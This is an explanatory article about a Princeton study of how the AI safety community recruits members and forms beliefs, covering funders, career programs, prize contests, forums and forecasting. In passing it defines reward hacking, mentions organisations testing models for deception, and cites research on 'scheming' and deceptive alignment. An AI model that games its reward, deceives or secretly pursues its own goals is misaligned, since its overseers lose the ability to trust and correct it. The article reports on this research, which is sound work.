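# Archana Ahlawat and the Princeton study of how the AI safety field was built

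## Archana Ahlawat and the origins of the study

Archana Ahlawat is a software engineer, investigative researcher and writer. She co-wrote "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" with Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who were her colleagues at Princeton University. The paper came out in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. It describes how people who fear catastrophe from advanced AI became a community, and how that community decides what it knows.

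Archana Ahlawat studied computer science and political science at Duke and then spent a year at Microsoft developing data analytics products, according to her profile at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). She was later a founding engineer at Color of Change, a racial justice nonprofit, where she built technology for social movements. As a fellow with Just Futures Law, she investigated surveillance technology and the companies that trade in personal data. She came to Princeton as an Emerging Scholar. Karen Rouse, introducing the center's new researchers, listed "the analysis of differing approaches to AI ethics" among Ahlawat's interests, which roughly describes the work she went on to do there.

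An online bibliography of computer science lists three papers from 2024 under Archana Ahlawat's name. One is the study. She is the first author of another, an interview-based paper on ethics staff in technology companies. The third is a technical paper on language models. It covers differential privacy, a way of training a model that limits how much it can reveal about any one person, and how this can amplify bias.

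### Safety, ethics and the far future

The study uses "AI safety" to mean the field that grew out of concern about the gravest risks of advanced AI, including human extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most tasks. A paper that followed their work, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into a technical agenda with five problems. They included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does.

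Other people use the term more broadly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a "Catastrophic Conception" of the field with a broader one that includes accidents, misuse and other harms from AI systems. It quotes the study, in which Ahmed and her co-authors wrote that safety practitioners want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events", as an example of the narrower view. The choice of definition affects who counts as working on AI safety. An engineer who tests whether a driverless car brakes in time counts under the broader definition but would hardly appear in the study.

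AI ethics is the usual name for research and advocacy on harms that AI systems already cause. In an interview on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed gave two examples: hiring software that learns from the CVs of mostly white, Ivy League men and then misjudges everyone else, and face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Commentators often describe the ethics and safety communities as opposed. The five authors mention this opposition but do not examine the ethics community in depth.

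The safety community came partly out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund ways of doing the most good. Ahmed traced EA to philosophy graduate students at Oxford and Cambridge who wanted to apply utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. One of their early proposals was "earning to give", which means taking the best-paid job available and donating a tenth of the income, then gradually more.

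Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects the two: an existential catastrophe could prevent all future generations from being born, so longtermists have strong reason to work against it, and many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. If the case for catastrophe from AI turns out to be weak, then poverty, global health and climate change look like better uses of the same money. It therefore matters a good deal how people in this field come to believe what they do about AI, which is what the Princeton group chose to study.

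For this, they borrowed two terms from the study of science. They define an epistemic community as a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. An epistemic culture is the set of habits, tools and institutions that such a group uses to decide what it knows. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the second term in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which she based on observing particle physicists and molecular biologists at work.

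The physicists belonged to very large collaborations and put much of their effort into understanding their detector, including its noise, its blind spots, and the background events that could be mistaken for a signal. The biologists worked at the bench in small groups, and when an experiment failed, they would often vary the procedure and try again without working out what had gone wrong. Both groups were doing respectable science, but they had different ideas about what to do with a doubtful result. Saying that AI safety has an epistemic culture is therefore not in itself a criticism, since every field has one.

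### The money of 2022

In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Justin Hendrix (2024) asked Ahmed about the study, and she began with Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2022 Bankman-Fried was a billionaire and effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was also financing the FTX Future Fund, a new grant-maker that gave to EA and longtermist causes.

Ahmed had been meeting people with these interests for years, at academic and industry events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She remembered them as a tight cluster outside the mainstream, though with members well placed to have influence, and she thought so much new capital might boost them. She also wanted to know how outsiders got involved. Some came for funding. The Future Fund's grantees included computer science professors who, by her account, saw the money as just another grant and did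 not look into the ideas behind it.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund dissolved, leaving it unclear whether the community would survive the loss. Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors why the work would have been worth doing if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. They answered that they would at least understand how AI hype cycles work, and what beliefs such a cycle can lead people to accept and build their lives and careers around. The community ended up growing. Ahmed has since compared the research to writing a contemporary history, before people forget the episodes that made one set of ideas look mainstream and forget that there were alternatives.

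That answer describes the episode as hype from the start, which is a judgment about AI as well as about the people who worry about it. Ahmed makes this judgment openly. She told Overthink that the public release of ChatGPT was in her opinion "a marketing stunt", and that universities and companies "so quickly fell for this hype". She gave these views in interviews after the work was done, and the interviews don't show how far Ahlawat or the other three share them.

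Ahmed had another reason besides the Future Fund. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that she came to the subject through her research on China, as talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China turned into talk of a race to AGI. The two accounts are compatible, because the race narrative explains why a specialist on Chinese technology policy would care about AGI and the Future Fund explains why the group started when it did.

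### The question and the material

The study opens with an imagined computer science student who wants to do some good. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds web forums on the future of AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She eventually notices that the community that influenced her main decisions is also influencing what companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI. The research question, which generalizes her case, is how social, intellectual and organizational practices develop and maintain the AI safety epistemic community.

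The claim the authors defend is that several overlapping groups, drawn together by EA, longtermism, AGI and existential risk, have merged into one community. They also claim that its ways of gaining members and its ways of producing knowledge reinforce each other. Their evidence comes from four places where both things happen:

- web forums and career advising,
- AI forecasting,
- research on AI safety,
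- prize competitions.

For example, a prize for the best essay on AI risk produces essays and also gives newcomers a reason to spend a month thinking about the subject in the community's terms.

Whether this amounts to one community is debatable. The authors' definition requires members to share values as well as methods, but Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they liked the community without agreeing with all the ideas. Such people fit her description of strong social ties reasonably well. They fit the definition less well unless agreement on the main points is enough, in which case someone would have to specify those points.

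*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, classes the study as an ethnography, research done by observing a group in its own settings, which here are forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The study itself promises "a rich analytical description" of the safety community. Such a description can establish that a practice exists and how it works, but it is poorly suited to finding out how common the practice is. The study also sets parallel communities aside, so it has no comparison group, and a reader cannot tell from it whether AI safety relies more on close networks than, say, AI ethics or academic economics does.

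Ahmed told Overthink that when the team wanted to know who does AI safety work, they began with the FTX Future Fund. From there they noticed that many people in the field had trained in computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books by Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Starting with a funder was sensible because the field had no professional register. But a funder with a philosophy tends to pick grantees with similar views, so a researcher who starts with a list of its grantees will probably find the field more united than one who starts with, for instance, the safety papers at a machine learning conference.

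### What alignment workers do all day

When Princeton CITP announced a seminar by Ahmed, it described two projects that the same five people were working on, the one on epistemic culture and another on the "emergent work practices" of people who specialize in AI alignment. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act on human values. Ahmed told Overthink that this means finding out what those values are, working out how to encode them in a system, and testing whether the system keeps to them in different circumstances.

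It is hard to say what each of these steps involves day to day, so the team asked alignment workers. If they think this is the way to a good future, what do they do each day, and how do they know they are getting there? Ahmed connects the question with Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist of AI who wanted to know what people are doing when they say they are doing AI. The companion project usefully complements the study, because forums and prize announcements are written for an audience, and a person's account of an ordinary workday may look quite different.

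### Minimum viable ethics

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), Ahlawat's own first-author paper, applies this approach to the other camp, AI ethics. Between February and July 2023, she interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics inside technology companies. Winecoff also co-authored the AI safety study, and Jonathan Mayer was at the same Princeton center.

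The interviewees came from eight companies. Half were from social media firms and half from firms that sell to other businesses. Most were engineers or product managers on ethics teams. Five were contractors or volunteers, some in roles that their company had not paid for. Ahlawat conducted every interview over Zoom, and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. She drafted a set of codes (labels for recurring themes). She and Winecoff then separately coded the same ten interviews and discussed their differences to refine the codes, and Ahlawat coded the rest.

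The three authors asked whether ethics staff manage to make their practices a routine part of the company, and whether the products change as a result. They treated these as separate questions because of what sociologists of organizations call decoupling. A company under outside pressure may set up an office, publish principles and require paperwork while its operations go on as before. Earlier research had found something like this in corporate privacy work, where companies produced extensive documentation but protected users weakly.

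The findings on the first question were fairly encouraging. When ethics teams started out, other employees typically had no obligation to work with them. One participant's team had managers, engineers and designers but no product, and had to search the company for products to work on. Teams like this relied on friendly contacts, workshops and the occasional product manager with a personal interest in fairness. At the more mature companies, though, a responsible AI review had become a normal step before release, alongside the privacy and security reviews. Some teams had built fairness measures into the company's system for A/B tests, in which engineers show different versions of a product to different users. Engineers testing a change could then see its effect on fairness alongside its effect on the business.

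Ethics staff could measure a problem without getting in anyone's way, but fixing it might delay a launch or remove a feature, and that decision belonged to the product team. A participant whose team had put a fairness measure into a system said, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

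In another dispute, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the function as a selling point, but it offered to follow the ethics team's advice elsewhere in the system. Several participants did not object to this division of power. They saw themselves as providers of information and thought product managers should make the final call.

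Their jobs were also insecure. Several were laid off before or after the interviews, and one said the work of such teams "really can be wiped out overnight". The ethics staff Ahlawat met depended on the goodwill of executives at the companies they were trying to restrain, whereas Ahmed describes AI safety as a field with its own philanthropies, nonprofits and think tanks. Ahlawat and colleagues do not draw this contrast themselves.

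Regulation was the most effective way to persuade product teams. One participant explained that if a lawyer said the law required something, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The law turns a speculative harm into a fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, which a company already knows how to weigh. The other argument that worked was about product quality. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is a worse product, and a platform that pays creators unequally by race will lose their trust. Some participants made this argument to avoid debating values, while others sincerely believed that ethical AI and good AI were the same thing. A public scandal could also give an ethics team unusual power for a while, and hurried fixes sometimes grew into lasting projects.

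Work that can't be justified by legal risk or product quality is hard to get done. A manager who works on fairness said that when there is no legal risk and fairness would make the product worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Small groups of users lose out because the quality argument depends on how many people a problem affects. One engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but a product team resisted because it saw only a "little sliver of content" that would not help its main targets. Another participant had worked on making AI systems more transparent until the team switched to legal compliance, and felt that the team now served the company and no longer its users.

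The title adapts "minimum viable product", software companies' term for the barest version of a product that they can release. Ahlawat and her co-authors use it to describe what they found, the barest version of ethics that a company will accommodate.

Their evidence covers only one side of the negotiations with product teams. Ahlawat did not seek out legal or policy staff, and she spoke to product managers only if they did ethics work. Many of her interviewees admitted that they knew little about how product teams made decisions. The paper therefore explains what it is like to lack authority much better than it explains why product teams refuse, and it does not count how often they do. Still, the interviewees were probably not trying to exaggerate their own importance, since they described their jobs as lacking authority.

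Since the law had the strongest influence, the three authors recommend more of it, with specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability and real penalties for companies that fall short. They are wary of vaguer rules. If legislators require only documents and procedures, a company's own lawyers and consultants are the first to decide what compliance means, and courts may later accept the existence of those procedures as proof of compliance. Legal scholars call this legal endogeneity. The paper's example is European data protection law, which lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but barely defines them.

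## How careers, grants and prizes built the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with a hypothetical student who goes from a campus group to a job building language models. The paper describes her path as an approximation of a real one, and Marius Hobbhahn's career was similar. In 2015, during his first week at university, someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence*. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, got a grant to do research on the side, paused his PhD for a training fellowship, and then founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deception.

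His story comes from Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Her team has funded organizations at nearly every stage of a path like his.

### From the campus group to the company

Campus groups offer students books, weekly discussions and friends. Another of Bergal's subjects, Gabe, received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, as a freshman at Harvard. He joined the seven to ten people who met in a dining hall to discuss it, then went to a long workshop in California. He became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team and eventually joined OpenAI. Such groups depend heavily on whoever runs them, so the organization Kairos gives student organizers money and training.

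After the campus group, the student in the study needs a job. The best-known source of advice is 80,000 Hours, a career service that grew out of EA and is named for the rough number of hours in a career. It offers a podcast, one-on-one advising and a job board. Hilton introduced its long article on AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, as written for people who had spent some time on the site but did not otherwise know EA. A student could therefore come across the case for taking existential risk seriously while looking for career advice.

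BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety. MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, pairs newcomers with research mentors. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described fellowships and boot camps like these as ways into a network that leads to AI companies, where someone might make $400,000 working on alignment at Anthropic. She noted that the 80,000 Hours job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and the UK government, as ways to prevent existential risk.

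The student in the study's example worries about AI but ends up building it, which is a little odd. The usual defense is that a company developing powerful models should have people inside it who care about safety. But 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* acknowledges critics who think the field has done more harm than good, partly by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. The example doesn't show whether the student is making AI safer or speeding it up.

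### How the test favored safety over ethics

80,000 Hours compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the usual version of the test, these are three factors that multiply to give the good that one more person can do:

good per extra person = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in the workforce) × (percent increase in the workforce per extra person)

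The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people work on existential risk from AI and 5,000 on AI ethics. One more person would increase the safety workforce by 2 percent or the ethics workforce by 0.02 percent. If the two problems were equally important and equally tractable, the newcomer would do a hundred times as much good in safety. A longtermist would also consider extinction far more important, which multiplies the advantage further.

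Ahmed summed up the early argument as "Everybody's working on ethics, but nobody's working on safety from existential risk." Ahlawat's interviewees would probably have doubted that everybody was working on ethics, since some of them did ethics work in roles their companies had not paid for. The argument also depends on treating "AI ethics" as a single problem. The term covers many different harms, and someone who counted the people working on each one separately would find some of them neglected too.

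Tractability is the factor with the least evidence. According to Ahmed, critical colleagues in computer science complained that safety is so loosely defined that measurable signs of progress are hard to find. If extra work barely reduces the risk, the product of the factors can be small even when the problem is very important and few people work on it. The ranking could still be right, but it depends on a guess about whether the research works.

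Ahmed's main objection is that there has been "a flip" and safety is no longer neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. By headcount alone, the neglectedness factor has fallen roughly thirtyfold. Someone could still defend the old ranking by arguing that the danger now looks closer or easier to reduce.

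80,000 Hours, the career service that helped to recruit AI safety researchers, now also applies the argument to field-building and recommends that more people do that work. It cites an estimate that programs will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, but only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received thousands of applications for one round of a policy fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. The recommendation fits the study's picture of a community whose practices sustain one another, although any fast-growing field short of managers would do the same.

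### Grants to people outside the community

Grants can bring people into the field who never joined a reading group. In her interview with Hendrix, Ahmed gave the example of course buyouts, in which a funder pays for a professor to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. The FTX Future Fund gave these to computer scientists. Buyouts are an efficient way to build a field because professors already have reputations and students, and they can publish on the funder's subject without sharing the funder's outlook.

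Some of this money also came through ordinary scientific channels. Ahmed told Overthink that philanthropies in this area had helped create a pool of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation. She probably meant Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of that size listed in *A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of the field's events and funding. A professor applying for a grant there might reasonably see nothing unusual about the money.

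Grantmakers also suggest projects. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, proposed that IAPS branch out from research and start a fellowship. IAPS had considered it before, and Hazell's advice and grant persuaded it to go ahead. Funders can also change what people work on without meaning to. The same guide warns that applicants may "bend over backwards" to follow a suggestion the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about.

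### Disclosure

When Ahmed presented the research at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether this community had a custom of disclosing funding, as researchers funded by the tobacco industry have to do. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had found "a hard opposite," with forum users advising each other not to mention that a project was related to EA, or to play it down. She called for more disclosure, which she thought would show how some voices crowd out others.

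She did not say which posts she meant or how many there were, but there is public evidence of something similar. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, recommended that recruiters emphasize existential risk more and effective altruism and longtermism less. This was reasonable, since a person can worry about AI killing everyone alive today without having a view about the far future.

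Crockett asked about funders, however, and leaving out a funder is different from leaving out a philosophy. Practice varies on disclosing funders. 80,000 Hours opens its guide to grantmaking by disclosing that Coefficient is its primary funder and the author's former employer. Ahmed's call seems right whatever one thinks of EA, because disclosure takes only one line and readers of a safety paper should be able to find out who paid for it.

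### A prize for changing the funder's mind

Prizes let a funder pose a question to the public. In September 2022, Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change the fund's beliefs about AI. He wrote that it was "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and that better answers could save the fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

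The main prizes depended on three probabilities. Beckstead described these as fair betting odds and said they were his own, not necessarily the whole team's.

| Proposition | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically reduces humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
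| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

Beckstead also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of these questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position. Three entries would get at least $50,000 each and between three and ten more would get $15,000 each, so the fund was promising at least $195,000 even if no entry changed its position. The fund would judge the entries itself, with no appeal. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events, could recommend extra awards for entrants the fund had overlooked.

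These terms invited disagreement only about certain things. Beckstead had named two great dangers, loss of control to AI systems and the concentration of power among their owners, and none of the three propositions covers the second. He had also said that the fund should possibly focus on "entirely different aspects of the problem". A reader pointed out that no one could win a prize for proving this. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could communicate and judge relatively cleanly.

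The same reader observed that showing that alignment would cost a tenth of what the fund expected could affect its spending as much as showing that the risk was a tenth as large. That argument also had no threshold to meet.

The competition also favored people the community already listened to. Entrants could publish elsewhere, but the fund would cross-post their work to the EA Forum. As Beckstead described it, an essay likely to win a large prize would first get a lot of positive attention or a recommendation from someone the fund trusted. This was a practical way to sort many entries, but it put critics without connections in the community at a disadvantage.

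FTX then collapsed, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest with different judges. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000. Several winners argued against the funder's fears. Their entries included "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", about the worry that a model might only pretend to share its developers' aims, and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe". A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views.

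The contest is better evidence that such prizes steer research toward particular questions than that they simply buy agreement. Skeptics won, but they did so by writing about what the contest asked, which was when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Researchers who thought these were the wrong questions had little reason to enter.

Essay contests are still popular. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* announced the results of a contest whose questions included how to manage a "coming torrent of funding". The organizer had planned to choose three winners but chose twelve.

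### Did money and advice change what people did?

The best evidence that field-building works comes from one of its funders. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them, without suggesting answers, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a program or organization that the team was funding. University groups led with 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 percent and EA conferences with 12 percent. Only 4 percent named Bostrom's writing.

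These are high numbers for an open-ended question, and the programs very likely made a difference to some people. But everyone surveyed was already in the field or entering it, so the survey doesn't account for students who attended the same groups and chose other careers, or for people who would have found safety work without help. Someone who was always going to do this work would probably also have used 80,000 Hours and remembered it fondly.

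Bergal's career stories include people who already worried about AI and people whose views changed. Max decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and that it mattered how it went, but did not know that anyone worked on this. Adam had long thought superintelligence would be frightening, and joined a reading group at college. The institutions turned their existing worry into a job. Aric, by contrast, was persuaded at a 2022 workshop that AI safety was a big deal, and Catherine became interested by arguing with friends from an EA group. One colleague who endorsed Bergal's essay said he "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless", but that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much sooner.

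80,000 Hours estimates that BlueDot's courses are responsible for nearly 100 careers in AI safety. The courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people around 10 percent more likely to join. The estimate would fall to about ten careers if the figure were 1 percent and rise to about 500 if it were 50 percent.

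The timing of grants gives limited evidence on whether money changed research agendas. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares grants with counts of papers found by keyword. Papers on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, with only about $1 million in grants specifically for that subject. Almost all dedicated grants for evaluations, which test what models can do, came in 2024 and 2025, after several groups had already started that work. In governance, by contrast, the grants came before the papers.

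If philanthropists had set the whole agenda, their funding should have preceded the research more often. But the comparison leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers, which is a large gap because Anthropic has produced some of the most prominent interpretability work. General grants to an organization may also pay for interpretability without being labeled that way. The data are evidence against the idea that philanthropists simply choose a topic and researchers follow, but they can't show that money had no effect.

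Better comparisons are possible. A funder could compare what applicants who narrowly won a grant published over the next three years with what those who narrowly lost published. If both groups wrote the same kind of papers, the grants went to people who were already convinced. A fellowship with far more qualified applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then compare those who got in with those who didn't. Researchers could also track universities before and after a campus group opened and compare them with similar universities that had none.

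FTX's bankruptcy also created an accidental experiment, because the Future Fund had paid some researchers and promised money to others who never received it. ChatGPT appeared in the same month and changed everyone's incentives, but it did so for both groups, so a difference between them would still be informative. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses network data on over 6,000 papers to show that safety and ethics researchers mostly stay within their own groups. For the professors with course buyouts, one could use similar data to check whether their co-authors and citations moved toward safety after the grant, and whether they stayed there when it ran out.

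On current evidence, groups and advice probably brought a fair number of people into the field and got many others there sooner. Hazell's grant to IAPS is a documented case of money changing what one organization did. Money and prizes could plausibly have redirected research across the field, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Who pays in 2026

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. The 2017 figure depends on what one counts. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists $43.2 million from Open Philanthropy that year, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, the total is still $13.2 million. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is more than forty times the 80,000 Hours figure for 2017, but only about nine times the $43.2 million.

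Governments have also become important funders. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from Britain's research agency ARIA, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its yearly totals for the biggest donor stop at 2024. The government sums it lists add up to about $339 million over several years, less than Coefficient gave in 2025 alone. The field has more funders than when Ahmed and her colleagues began, but it still depends very heavily on one of them.

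A large share of this money goes to field-building. In 2025, Bergal's capacity-building team, which now works mostly on AI, gave away over $150 million. Its 11 staff made up a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers.

The next large donors will probably be people whom AI companies have made rich. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once the companies go public. A small fraction of that would exceed all the funding the field has now. Such donations would also make Crockett's comparison with tobacco much closer, since researchers who test whether AI companies' products are dangerous would be paid with money made from those products.

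### Leaving effective altruism behind

Many people in AI safety have stopped calling themselves effective altruists. 80,000 Hours now focuses on AI, and AI safety groups are displacing effective altruism groups on some campuses.

In an October 2025 essay, William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism (EA), described colleagues who see EA as a legacy movement that did its job by spotting AI early, and others who want it to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that EA work on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups and the governance of space. He also thought the movement had worried too much about its brand since FTX collapsed, and he wanted experienced members to acknowledge their affiliation publicly.

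In one of the gloomier replies, an organizer said the movement was broken and might not be fixable. The organizer had been putting more and more time into a local ethical humanist society. In a separate essay, another effective altruist regretted the drift on moral grounds, fearing that people who play down their values to gain influence will eventually lose those values. He had also met people who finished BlueDot's course apparently unaware that existential risk was a concern.

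That last detail complicates Ahmed's complaint about playing down EA ties, because if recruiters leave the philosophy out for long enough, many of the people they recruit will have no such ties. By 2026, the methods, the training programs and the main funder unite the field more than shared values do, though the study's definition also requires shared values.

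## Forums, forecasts and probabilities: how the community decides what to believe

The student in the study's opening example reads safety research on web forums in her spare time. LessWrong is home to the rationalists, a community that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to think more clearly. The EA Forum serves effective altruists. The AI Alignment Forum, which is for technical research, opened in October 2018 and replaced a smaller site from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review.

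### Publishing without referees

At a journal, an editor sends each paper to a few experts, who can ask for changes or recommend rejection. On a forum, the author posts the work without needing anyone's approval, and no one is obliged to read it. Readers vote on it and argue about it in the comments, sometimes within hours, and the votes affect how many other people see it. Other researchers can start building on it the same day. Ahmed told Overthink that this research is "not peer reviewed", and that the community feels such urgency that people extend one another's work very quickly.

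Anyone can submit a paper to a journal, but the Alignment Forum restricts who can post. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to qualify. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

The main argument for forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers equivalent at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to wait for peer review. Peer review also works badly in machine learning. Some overworked reviewers hand the papers to ChatGPT, a practice that ICML, one of the main conferences, has publicly condemned. Machine learning researchers generally now put their papers online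 before peer review, so posting on forums differs less from the field's usual practice than it would in a field like medicine.

Forums also make it easier to criticize work in public than most journals do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the best-known measurements of AI progress, which come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. ErnestScribbler published the code and asked for the data needed to check one remaining source of bias.

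Critics of forums mostly object to their narrow readership. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because people who write only for their colleagues seldom hear from anyone who rejects their premises. They can also miss what outsiders already know. Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

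Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They warned that people already worried about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behavior, especially when a small, close-knit set of authors writes most of the papers.

There is a little data on how often anyone checks this research. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could still be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also had no matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers, which may do no better. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations seriously, which is more candor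 than one would expect if the field were an echo chamber.

Open comments are a good way to catch mistakes in code, but commenters are much less likely to question an assumption most of them share, such as the belief that very powerful AI is coming soon.

### How forecasting works

The community usually handles such beliefs by putting numbers on them. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call forecasting one of the pillars of how the AI safety community forms its beliefs. They cite the study to explain how this came about. The essay and the study are not entirely independent, since Ahmed gave feedback on the paper behind the essay.

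A timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when AI will reach some milestone. People usually quote the median, the date by which they think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will have reached it. A probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", is the chance someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. People often don't specify the date or the exact disaster, which makes their figures hard to compare. They also judge the same figure differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

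Researchers collect forecasts through surveys, tournaments and websites such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability and change it later. They also use the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used it to decide which questions AI forecasters should work on, when there had been little research on the subject.

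The organizers then usually pool the answers by taking the average or the median. This works surprisingly well because individual errors partly cancel out. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) reports that a simple average of all forecasts in the blog's tournament scored at the 95th percentile. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes.

Once the outcome is known, a forecaster can calculate a Brier score:

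Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

Forecasts are scored against the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. For example, one Metaculus question was whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, so the outcome was 1. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives the pooled forecasts.

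| Date | Pooled forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2021 | 34% | 0.44 |
| January 28, 2022 | 45% | 0.30 |
| February 11, 2022 | 70% | 0.09 |

Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, and the first two forecasts scored worse than that. They may still have been reasonable, because events with a 34 percent chance happen about a third of the time.

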